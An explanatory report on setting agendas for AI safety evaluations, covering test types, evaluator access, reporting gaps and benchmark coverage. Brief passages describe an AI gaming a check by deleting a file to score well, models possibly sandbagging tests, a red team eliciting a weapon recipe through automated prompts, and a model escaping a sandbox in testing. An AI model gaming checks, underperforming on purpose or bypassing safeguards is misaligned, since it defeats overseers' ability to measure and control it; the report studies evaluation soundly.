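# How AI regulators and deployers can set the agenda for safety evaluation research

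## What is a safety evaluation, and who decides which ones get built?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or safeguards. AI companies, government bodies and independent researchers run these tests mainly on large general-purpose models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), the basic reason for testing is that no tool yet fully explains how such a model works, so people can only estimate its abilities indirectly.

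Governments began to run these tests themselves in 2023. That November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government set up the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls it the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety. It was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its model proves dangerous. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks.

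The researchers and companies that build safety tests often decide which ones get built. The people who must act on the results include regulators (public bodies with legal power to set or enforce rules on AI) and deployers (organisations that use an AI system, usually one that someone else built, in their own work). Whether regulators and deployers can influence that decision depends on who builds the tests, who pays for them, who holds the models and who reads the findings.

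### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what a system can do when someone tries to get the best out of it. AISI, for instance, has a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026.

A test of tendency, or propensity, measures what a system does when it could act in more than one way. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which checks whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. The test covers five languages, in text and speech.

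A safeguards test measures how hard it is to get past the protections a developer has put around a model. The New York Times watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of a home-made anthrax weapon. It refused. The experts then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

A model can do well on one kind of evaluation and badly on another. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models access to dangerous tools and recorded whether they used them. It found that this tendency had little to do with general capability and changed with circumstances. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had low rates of misuse under standard conditions (2.2% and 7.8%), but models of this kind had rates of up to 59.3% under pressure. A regulator who has seen only capability test results therefore knows little about how a model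 will behave, and a good score on a tendency test holds only for the conditions tested.

No safety evaluation proves that a system is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst that a model could do, so most evaluations tend to understate the danger. It cites a competition in which entrants found over 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems.

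### The ladder of cost and realism

*Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025), a talk about work at the US think tank RAND, puts the main evaluation methods in order. Each method takes more money, time and expertise than the one before it, and comes closer to what people would do with a model in the real world.

Multiple-choice questions, which Wei compared to a school-leaving exam, are at the bottom. They take little work to run because a computer can mark them. Open-ended questions come next. The model must write its own answer, which is harder to mark, so AISI asks specialists to write a marking scheme, has another language model apply it, and checks that model's marks against those of human experts. Long-form tasks, a format that Wei credited to AISI, are higher still. They give the model a complex goal, and it has to work through the steps in between, alone or with some help.

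At the top are uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. They are usually randomised controlled trials. The comparison group may have an ordinary search engine, so the study measures what the AI adds to tools people already have. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that call for similar skills and must then show that these are fair substitutes.

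AISI also relies on expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand. Wei's ladder has no separate rung for it. Red teaming goes deeper than automated testing but covers fewer topics, and the specialists usually try each scenario only once.

Since nobody can afford the top of the ladder for every risk, evaluators need a rule for when to climb. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, set out a pilot with three tiers:

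- Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and a report.
- If these suggest a relevant increase in capability, the team spends one to two weeks on manual work and some red teaming.
- A large jump, or a worrying finding at the previous stage, leads to full red teaming and possibly an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

The weak point of tiered testing is its assumption that quick early tests predict the results of more thorough later ones. AISI listed whether they do as an open question. If the quick test misses a danger, nobody runs the thorough one. Quick tests also leave little time for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, so a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard. AISI advised against making strong claims from automated tests alone, but a regulator with two weeks to decide has time for little else.

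### Who builds the tests, and who sees the results

Developers do much of the testing of their own models, at their own expense. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading AI companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. Developers also choose which dangers to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers, most of which cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less attention, although both are prominent risks.

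Government institutes are a newer group. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Its US counterpart is part of the standards agency NIST. It was called CAISI until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The New York Times put its budget for the year at about $10 million. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and compares American systems with those of rival countries.

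Outside government and the AI companies, RAND builds tests mainly for policymakers and keeps the teams that build them financially independent of industry. Academics and specialist firms such as Pattern Labs, where Gekker and colleagues wrote their paper, also design evaluations. Another organization often funds the work. AISI, for example, paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how to measure the automation of their own field, and in November 2024 it offered a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities.

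All these outsiders need a model to test, and before release only its developer can provide one. AISI gets this access through voluntary cooperation. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models can show that they meet the AI Act by signing the GPAI *Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories whose models pose large-scale risks promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access once a model is on the market, including to the version with the fewest safety measures. They may refuse if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Evaluators need no permission to test a model with published weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can download), and CAISI has tested Chinese models of this kind.

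Who sees the results of an evaluation varies. Developers publish summaries in model cards, the documents released with new models. Signatories of the GPAI Code of Practice also send a fuller report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. AISI publishes some of its work, including what the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as an accessible summary of two years of testing, but it shares a good deal only with certain agencies and companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that policymakers still have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test their systems.

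AISI and CAISSI are not regulators. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute would not determine regulation, take responsibility for any release decision or declare any system safe. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with companies, and is tasked with guarding against what it regards as unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. When AISI's red team gets past a chatbot's safeguards, it tells the company, which decides on the repair. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that this voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance. It called for legal powers and for testing AI systems in the settings where people use them, in collaboration with each sector's regulators. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office has both a mandate to evaluate models and the power to enforce rules on them.

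### From decision to action

An information need is what a decision-maker must find out before choosing between actions, such as approving, restricting or buying a system. "How capable is this model?" is not an information need, because no particular answer would change what anyone does. Once the decision is clear, the next steps are to define the question, design a test to answer it, and act on the result.

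In an example from Gekker and colleagues, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs a test about nuclear plants. The official then limits the concern to insiders, who already work at the sites. Skill at researching a target from outside now matters little, because insiders know the target. The relevant skill is then moving from one computer to others inside a network while still running malicious code. The threshold, a result fixed in advance at which the decision changes, could be doing this without standard security software detecting it. Each limit the official sets rules out tests that an evaluator might otherwise have spent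 months building.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) gives an example of an evaluation result leading to action. During testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model built an attack that broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own framework, which then required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI had written the threshold, and it also judged the evidence and chose the response, without a regulator or deployer having to ask the question.

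Evaluation results often don't lead to action. Wei complained that many evaluations simply produce a number, which a policymaker with a minute to spare cannot interpret. He proposed tying the number to a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a given harm, and then to something the policymaker can do about that harm. AISI similarly wrote that evaluators cannot turn test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling.

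### Supply-led and demand-led agendas

A research agenda is supply-led when people build the tests that interest them or that they are able to build, and demand-led when they start from what users of the results must decide. Published research looks mostly supply-led. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 125 papers into six approaches. Benchmarks, standardised sets of tasks for comparing systems, made up 57% of the sample, and safety-focused testing made up 10%. Only four papers, about 3%, measured how AI systems affected people who used them for real tasks. The survey did not list regulators among the typical evaluators for any of the six approaches. The team picked papers for variety, so these shares are rough, and they would not include confidential government work.

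The pattern exists partly because studies with human participants are slow and raise ethical and practical difficulties. A misunderstanding over words may also contribute. Burden and colleagues note that developers and regulators use "capability evaluation" for a test of whether a system is safe to release, while organisations that want to adopt AI use the same phrase for a test of whether a system can do a particular job.

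According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, xAI based the risk thresholds in its framework on public benchmark scores. A company that does this will act on dangers that already have a public benchmark and may miss others.

There is still a good case for letting researchers follow their own judgement, because users cannot ask about a danger they have never heard of. Signatories of the GPAI Code of Practice promise to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which no prior request could specify. Following demand also introduces bias. Wei advised evaluators to pick capabilities that policymakers care about and can act on through existing tools, such as export controls, even where those capabilities are not the most worrying in isolation. An agenda chosen this way takes on the policymakers' blind spots and depends on evaluators guessing correctly what policymakers want.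 AISI took a mixed approach in 2024, prioritising the gravest potential harms, areas where government has special expertise, and work that others were not already doing.

Users can state their needs directly through a single request or a standing channel, which is a lasting arrangement for stating needs and getting answers. AISI's pilot study with the UK government's Future of Work Unit was a single project, on how much AI models raise productivity in common workplace tasks. NIST announced a memorandum between what was then CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US federal government. That arrangement is closer to a standing channel because it supports evaluating AI at the point of purchase, and purchases recur.

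AISI designs, reviews and approves its tests, and even drafts its reports, before it receives a model, because the developer may be about to release it. A regulator that makes a request when the model arrives can therefore get answers only from tests that already exist. If it wants a new test, especially an uplift study, it has to ask well before the developer has a model to release.

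## What do regulators and deployers need to know that published evaluations do not tell them?

Published evaluations often give a score without the details regulators and deployers need to judge it, and for some decisions nobody has published a relevant test. Researchers have documented these gaps fairly well. They know much less about what users of evaluations want, and their research rarely covers deployers.

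### What people in policy ask for

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) built a website that collects evaluation results from many sources and flags reasons to be careful with them. Between February and April 2026, they interviewed potential users. They report 10 interviews in the abstract, but their participant list has 12 entries.

Five of the 12 worked in policy. Two ran evaluations at a government agency without regulatory powers, and a third led an evaluation team at a European government agency, so these three produced evaluations as well as reading them. The other two were a government policy assistant in the EU and the policy head of a non-profit. None of the job descriptions mentions a regulator or someone who chose AI products for an organisation.

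The interviewers asked each person what they were trying to decide, what information that took and what was usually missing. They also let people try the website. The policy interviewees mostly talked about how to read a score:

- All five wanted a clear takeaway, because policymakers have little time to work through technical detail.
- All five wanted to know who had reported a score, and whether that was the model's developer or someone independent.
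- All five discussed the trouble with treating a benchmark as a single number, when it may mix easy and hard subjects or several kinds of risk.
- Four raised the problem of scores that nobody else can reproduce.
- Two found it hard to compare results across models.

Policy people also cared more than technical people about whether a score was documented well enough to interpret it for a decision. The team summarized these findings in a profile of a typical policy reader, whose main question is "Can I trust this claim for decision-making, and what are the caveats?" The website's summary view is meant to answer this question. For each benchmark, it shows what the test measures, the main caveat and the intended use. Where a technical setting is missing, it shows a plain sentence about what the testers failed to document.

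These requests concern the quality of evidence, but an information need also has to include the decision the information is for. The portrait mentions governance decisions, risk assessments and deployment guidelines only in general terms. The interviews therefore help show what makes a score usable, but reveal little about which new tests a regulator would order.

For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed 10 experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies about how evaluators report their work. Most of the experts' listed roles involve designing, building or writing up evaluations, or researching evaluation policy. Four experts saw value in reports that give priority to different details for different groups of readers. Three said people judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and by impressions of their earlier work.

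Two of the experts said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge. Staufer and colleagues concluded that auditors currently use the reports more than policymakers do. This conclusion is plausible, but the two experts' account of policymakers is second-hand, since one was a policy researcher and the other supported evaluation and standards work.

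Both sets of interviews can show that a need exists, but with only ten or twelve people, they can't show how common it is. A need shared by "all five policy interviewees" may not be common among policymakers in general. Reuel and colleagues found their participants through their own contacts, mostly in North America, and warn that they may have missed critical voices. A hospital or bank choosing between two AI products would have to guess whether its questions resemble those of a government tester.

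### Details that reports leave out

The website also let Reuel and colleagues audit the public record. By June 2026, the site held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

The team checked whether each entry, meaning one model's score on one benchmark under one scoring rule, recorded the settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked only for temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and the maximum answer length. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. For tests in which a model acts over many steps with tools, the team also looked for the plan and limits the testers had set, and found neither in any entry.

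In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had published results for the same model and benchmark, the developers had recorded none of the basic settings, while the outsiders had recorded 16.6% of them.

Published scores for the same model can vary widely, probably because of differences in set-up. Three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. A deployer who saw only the lowest score might choose another model. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations in 181 cases across the database, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale.

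Such comparisons are rare, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on benchmarks of multi-step tasks, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A regulator who reads a safety score in this database is therefore usually reading an outsider's result, with no second result to check it against.

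Some of these figures partly reflect the database itself. The software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right in 77.4% of a sample of 200. Wrongly splitting one benchmark into two makes results look less corroborated than they are, and wrongly merging two creates false disagreements. Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, but the website had a descriptive card for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card scored 93% for documentation and those without scored 11%. The low median may therefore reflect missing cards more than poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators. The missing test settings are stronger evidence, although the original publication may sometimes include a setting that the database lacks.

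A regulator who relies on a full evaluation report may still not learn who chose and paid the evaluators, or what access and resources they had. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 such reports from 2023 to early 2025, 13 from AI developers and seven from outside evaluators, including AISI and the non-profit METR. Each report could get up to two points on each of nine features, such as the reasons for the method, its limits and the evaluators' identity. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25 on average) and how (1.15). They did worst on what access and resources the evaluators had (0.35) and on who had chosen and paid the evaluators (0.15).

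Only seven of the 20 reports stated what access, computing power or time the evaluators had. If a model failed to carry out a cyberattack in testing, a regulator often cannot tell whether the evaluators tried for a day or a month, or whether they had a version of the model without safeguards. None of the reports described the conditions under which its findings would no longer hold, such as further training or a new use for the model, so users of a year-old report have to work out for themselves whether it still applies.

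The scores measure how fully a report describes the work, not how good the work was. An evaluator that says it had no outside review, and explains why, can earn full marks for that feature. The scale is also coarse, with only three possible scores.

Existing rules do little to fill this gap. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards, international statements and company policies. Eight required or recommended that evaluators disclose details such as how they were selected and paid. Only two required or recommended disclosing evaluators' access and resources, and one of these was the EU's AI Act, which the researchers read together with a draft of its code of practice. The EU's AI Office receives fuller reports than the public does, so it may have details that deployers, or regulators outside the EU, cannot see.

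### Dangers that popular benchmarks miss

Better documentation would not help a regulator if the test had nothing to do with the danger. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how closely popular benchmarks match the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code. They used public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find which benchmarks the companies used. They kept the five that seemed most relevant to the code and added the newer *Humanity's Last Exam*, for a total of 194,955 questions.

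There were too many questions to label by hand, so the team used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which capabilities and tendencies each question tested. To check its work, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. The model's agreement with the experts was high, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

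More than 100,000 questions tested whether a model states falsehoods as fact, and about 56,000 tested for discriminatory bias. Only 31 tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks, 17 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, and five tested autonomy. The team found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or doing AI research.

Even large question counts can overstate how well a risk is covered. MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, supplied most of the questions on false statements, because the labelling treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a made-up one. Prandi and colleagues linked 88.2% of all the questions to harmful manipulation, one of the code's four large-scale risks, but nearly all of these were about falsehood or bias. Only 642 tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive. The team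 drew the links itself, since the code has no table matching questions to risks.

The result depends heavily on which benchmarks the team chose. They left out coding benchmarks, which are closer than exam questions to cyberattacks and AI research. Their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used a test listed as SecureBio, but it isn't among the six. Exam questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model evades oversight, and the study didn't cover other kinds of tests. AISI's simulated network attack and OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of Astra would not qualify.

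The expert check is weak for rare subjects too. If only 17 of nearly 195,000 questions concern CBRN threats, a sample of 597 probably contains none of them. High agreement on the sample is therefore weak evidence of how many such questions the model overlooked.

The narrower conclusion in Prandi and colleagues' abstract still stands: public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a company has assessed the risks the EU cares about. This matters in practice because some companies, including xAI, tie their risk thresholds to such benchmarks.

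### Everyday harms, and facts that only developers have

Many deployers worry about more ordinary problems than the large-scale risks in the EU code. They may want to know whether a model works worse for some customers than others, leaks personal data or uses a lot of energy. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in 186 reports developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for an evaluation with enough detail to understand and interpret.

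Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64, with a gap in all seven subjects. Part of the gap probably comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for outside studies subject by subject and, apart from public leaderboards and some manual additions, kept only peer-reviewed work. It scored developers' reports on every subject, including those they didn't mention, which lowered their average. An outside study that didn't cover bias would not have come up in a search for bias, so the omission would not have lowered the outside average.

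The figures over time compare developers with developers, so they don't have this weakness. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta published strong evaluations of bias for its early Llama models but only vague remarks for the most recent release in the study.

Outsiders can fill some gaps in developers' reporting by running their own tests for bias or offensive content, but they cannot find out how much energy a company used to train a model, or how it treated the workers who labelled its data and moderated its content. Only 8.06% of developers' reports covered those workers at all, and outside studies had almost nothing on them.

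Ten interviews with people at for-profit and non-profit developers suggest why these gaps exist. One said that companies often run evaluations only if doing so helps to sell the product, affects business figures "or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies preferred to report nothing. One interviewee said that companies put heavy effort into testing for offensive content, and another linked this to companies' fear for their reputation. Other gaps exist because researchers still lack reliable ways to measure privacy risks or working conditions. Like the other interviews, these ten can suggest motives but cannot show how common they are. The team also got few replies from outside Europe and North America.

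The study is of limited use to deployers because it covers models before anyone builds them into a product. Reuel and colleagues argue that a product needs tests designed for its setting, and that developers of the underlying model often lack the knowledge to design them. A company that adds a model to its recruitment process needs to know how the model behaves with the company's own instructions, applicants and staff. The developer's report cannot show this, however thorough it is.

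### Foreign policy: a user with almost no tests

Published evaluations can leave out much of what a particular user, such as a foreign ministry, needs to know. Governments are exploring language models for analysis, planning and decision support in diplomacy and defence. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) searched for published research that tests AI on such work.

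One review used a keyword search to rank 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, of research on AI, AI governance and subjects close to statecraft published between 2018 and April 2026. With help from language models, the reviewers judged the top 1,370, and only 12 papers qualified. Five tested AI on something close to real statecraft, such as the risk that a model escalates a crisis or shows bias over disputed territory. The other seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*. The reviewers also checked 500 records that the search had ruled out and found none that should have counted.

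A larger group of 413 papers covered related subjects, especially cyber operations and general negotiation. Pozniak and Sania doubt that the results of these papers carry over. An agent's success at negotiating a good price doesn't show that it can help arrange a lasting ceasefire.

Foreign policy has been neglected in testing, but it is also hard to test. Governments have a huge range of possible moves and hide what they want, so evaluators often have no correct answer to score against. What counts as success is also a political question, because a government may want security, trade and re-election all at once.

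States also rarely say which AI systems they use or for what, and suppliers have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so researchers outside government struggle to learn what they should be testing. The count of 12 papers covers only public work, and governments may have classified tests, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge. The search could also have missed papers whose titles and abstracts don't mention foreign policy.

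Their remedy is to begin with the user's work. Researchers would break a job such as crisis monitoring into small tasks and write a task card for each, a structured specification of what to test. For spotting signs of escalation, the card would set out the scenario, the signals that the system receives, the ways in which those signals may mislead and the conditions under which the system should be uncertain. It would also have to settle three matters:

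- **The human role.** An accountable person has to take back responsibility at each point in the work.
- **The scoring.** Some results can be checked directly and some need expert judgement, while others have no answer that a test could settle.
- **The baseline.** Where possible, researchers should compare people alone, the model alone and the two together, and compare all of them with the way the institution works now.

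Pozniak and Sania outline five diplomatic tasks for an AI system: mapping the parties' interests, detecting escalation, suggesting policy options, reviewing draft agreements and monitoring whether parties keep to them. For escalation, they would check whether the system's confidence matches how often it is right, how many false alarms it raises and whether an adversary can fool it. A ministry could use these results, but not a general score for "diplomatic ability", to decide whether to let analysts rely on the system's warnings.

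The proposal has not been put into practice, and nobody has shown that the cards lead to better tests. Pozniak and Sania drew the five tasks from published literature, not from interviews with diplomats, so their agenda starts from what they think users need. Foreign ministries would still have to confirm that these are the right tasks.

### Where the findings conflict

Prandi and colleagues found that benchmarks cover bias heavily, while the study of social impacts found that developers report little about it. Both can be right because the first team counted benchmark questions and the second counted results that developers published. A single benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96.4% of the bias questions, and only two of the five companies used it. A deployer worried about bias therefore has a ready-made test, but often no result from the developer for the model it wants to buy.

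The evidence on outside evaluators is less consistent. They scored 2.64 out of 3 in the study of social impacts, but recorded only 16.6% of the basic settings in the comparison in *Evaluation Cards*. The two measures made different demands, since a study can explain its findings well without listing every setting. The study of social impacts also drew largely on peer-reviewed papers. In *Audit Cards*, outsiders had only a small lead. Averaging its scores for each report gives 0.98 out of 2 for the seven outside reports and 0.80 for the thirteen from developers. Independence seems to help with reporting, but how much it helps depends heavily on the measure.

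The studies also imply different remedies. *Audit Cards* and *Evaluation Cards* treat the problem mainly as one of reporting, which standard formats could ease. Prandi and colleagues, like Pozniak and Sania, think the tests themselves are missing. A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between better reporting and new tests, and a more complete report on the wrong test would be poor value. More detailed reports also take evaluators longer to write, and policymakers already say they have too little time to read.

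Some of these studies share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate teams would be. Anka Reuel of Stanford University is an author of three of them, and Jeba Sania worked on both the foreign-policy study and the study of social impacts.

The table matches each gap with a user and a decision. The studies rarely name a decision, so every decision except the one in the foreign-policy row is an illustration.

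| User | Decision | What the user needs to know | What is publicly available | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator of general-purpose models | Whether a developer has assessed the gravest risks | Results on cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control | Almost nothing in six popular benchmarks; other tests exist, but developers publish only part of the results | *Bench-2-CoP* |
| Official reading a benchmark score | Whether to rely on it | Who reported it, under what settings, and the main caveat | A score, usually from one party and without all the settings | *Evaluation Cards* |
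| Regulator reading an evaluation report | Whether a finding of low risk is sound and still holds | The evaluators' access, time and funding, and when the result expires | Access or resources in 7 of 20 reports; no expiry conditions in any | *Audit Cards* |
| Deployer using AI in recruitment | Whether to adopt a model, and with what checks | How it treats different groups in the deployer's own setting | Thin reports from developers; better outside studies, mostly of well-known models and not of finished products | *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* |
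| Public buyer with environmental targets | Which supplier to choose | Energy use and emissions | Little, and less since late 2023; outsiders depend on developers' data | *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* |
| Foreign ministry | Whether analysts may use AI to spot signs of escalation | False alarms, resistance to deception, and performance against current practice | Five studies close to real statecraft and seven based on games | *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* |

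## How does a decision become a question that an evaluator can test?

Gekker and colleagues turn a decision into a testable question in four steps: name the decision, model the risk, pick the capability that matters most and set a threshold for it. A usable request to an evaluator also specifies how to run the test, what to compare the result with, what to report and when the result expires.

### The decision and the risk model

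The evaluator needs to know who will make the decision and how that person will use the result. Gekker and colleagues ask whether the result will be the only basis for the decision, and whether experts will study it or an automatic system will turn it into a verdict. An automatic verdict needs a single, unambiguous number. Experts can use more detailed results, such as a record of how far a model got at each stage of an attack.

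The risk model then connects the system to a harm. Gekker and colleagues start from a broad threat, such as AI helping security experts build cyber weapons that only states could build before, and narrow it to a scenario with a particular kind of target and a time frame. Because nobody can list every threat in advance, they suggest revising the risk model as the tests develop.

The user should also say which kind of risk matters. Absolute risk is all the danger from the system. Marginal risk is the danger the system adds beyond that of tools people already have, such as search engines. Residual risk is the danger that remains if nobody gets past the safeguards. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model may care most about marginal risk, while a hospital buying a finished product may care most about residual risk. An evaluator who guesses wrong may test the model with its safeguards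 off when the user needed them on.

For a deployer, the harm often comes from its own staff's use of the system, with no attacker involved. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to write a risk model for this situation, using the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants for safety-critical posts. Staff and managers first state their worries in their own words, such as whether the tool saves time or creates rework. The team then turns each worry into something it can define and observe, which for time and rework is productivity.

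The team also writes down how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome. A ranking may influence recruiters by determining which applications they see first, and busy recruiters may accept the top names. Testing the model alone wouldn't show whether they do, so the brief separates questions that can be answered by testing the model's outputs from those that require watching people at work. Holmes and colleagues offer the rail operator as an illustration, so it isn't evidence that the method improves decisions. Pozniak and Sania's task cards serve a similar purpose for foreign ministries.

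### Which link to test

A test can inform only some of the many links in a risk model. Gekker and colleagues favour testing three kinds of capability: those that an attacker needs but lacks, those that make up the hardest part of the work, and those that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

In advice from RAND, Wei recommends testing something that policymakers already worry about and can act on, for instance through the Biological Weapons Convention. Wei also recommends keeping the test as simple and realistic as possible, and briefly explaining the risk and the available responses in the report.

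The two approaches can conflict, because an attacker's main obstacle may be something that no existing policy addresses. If the user names the decision first, much of this conflict disappears, because the decision shows what the user can do. Wei's advice on choosing a capability is therefore most useful to evaluators who have no request to work from.

### The threshold

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure, closely tied to the threat, and easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results will agree on whether the system has crossed it. Arguments about the threshold do much less damage during test design than when a release depends on the answer. For this reason, they prefer thresholds for what a model can do over thresholds for how much risk is acceptable.

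In Gekker and colleagues' cybersecurity example, the official could set the threshold at code that moves through a network and causes damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. Evaluators could run the code against the security products that infrastructure operators in that country use. Gekker and colleagues don't explain why they chose 10%, but a real official would have to explain the choice of threshold.

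A fixed threshold also helps evaluators detect gradual increases in danger. Wei warned that each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no single release causes alarm even though the total increase is large. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would miss the total increase.

### Instructions for the evaluator

Once the threshold is set, the evaluator needs to know how to run the test. The most widely agreed guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It completed the document, its first on best practice, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

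The network asks evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test. They should then define the construct, which is the concept or ability the test is supposed to measure, say what the definition leaves out, and explain why the chosen tasks are relevant to the construct. A saturated benchmark, on which the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart, is a poor choice for comparing those models. Human or AI baselines help because a score of 10% could be strong or weak, depending on how hard the tasks are.

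Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to elicit better performance, but doing this on the questions they later report inflates the score. The network suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets, with two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. It calls these shares a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

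Evaluators should also:

- record whether the model's safeguards were on or off;
- run several trials of each question;
- check automatic marking against human marking on a representative sample;
- keep full logs;
- report the uncertainty in the result.

A test of typical performance should resemble normal use. In comments on a related NIST draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and that reliability should be a separate objective. An adviser that usually answers correctly, but sometimes answers the same question differently, may be unsuitable for a hospital.

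The guidance covers only existing tests that are marked automatically. It excludes building new tests, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes interpreting results, so a user can follow all of it and still not know what a score implies for the decision. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST published a draft four-stage method in August 2026 for organisations that want to design their own assessments.

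### From test task to real harm

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they test it on a substitute, or proxy task. The step from this task to the real harm is the weakest part of turning a decision into a testable question. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on catastrophic risks from AI.

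A low score on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model that fails the proxy must also fail at the real task. Suppose a model cannot move from one computer to another in a simulated network. An official who concludes that it cannot help an insider attack a water company could be wrong, because the model might help the insider write a message that persuades a colleague to hand over a password. The simulation had no colleagues in it, so it could not reveal this route. Running it a thousand more times would make the score more precise but would not correct the official's error.

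Success on a proxy can mislead too. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system whose output had to match the contents of a file. The system deleted the file and submitted nothing, which earned it a nearly perfect score.

Barnett and Thiergart identify two other assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant threats, and they must have drawn out the model's full abilities. All three assumptions are easier to defend for misuse by people, because experts can hope to think of the routes that human attackers would find. An AI system acting on its own might use a route that no human would consider, and it might also deliberately underperform on the test.

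Claims about future models need still more assumptions. Companies plan to watch for warning signs, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the warning signs do come first, and early enough for the company to stop before the dangerous abilities appear. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show that either condition holds.

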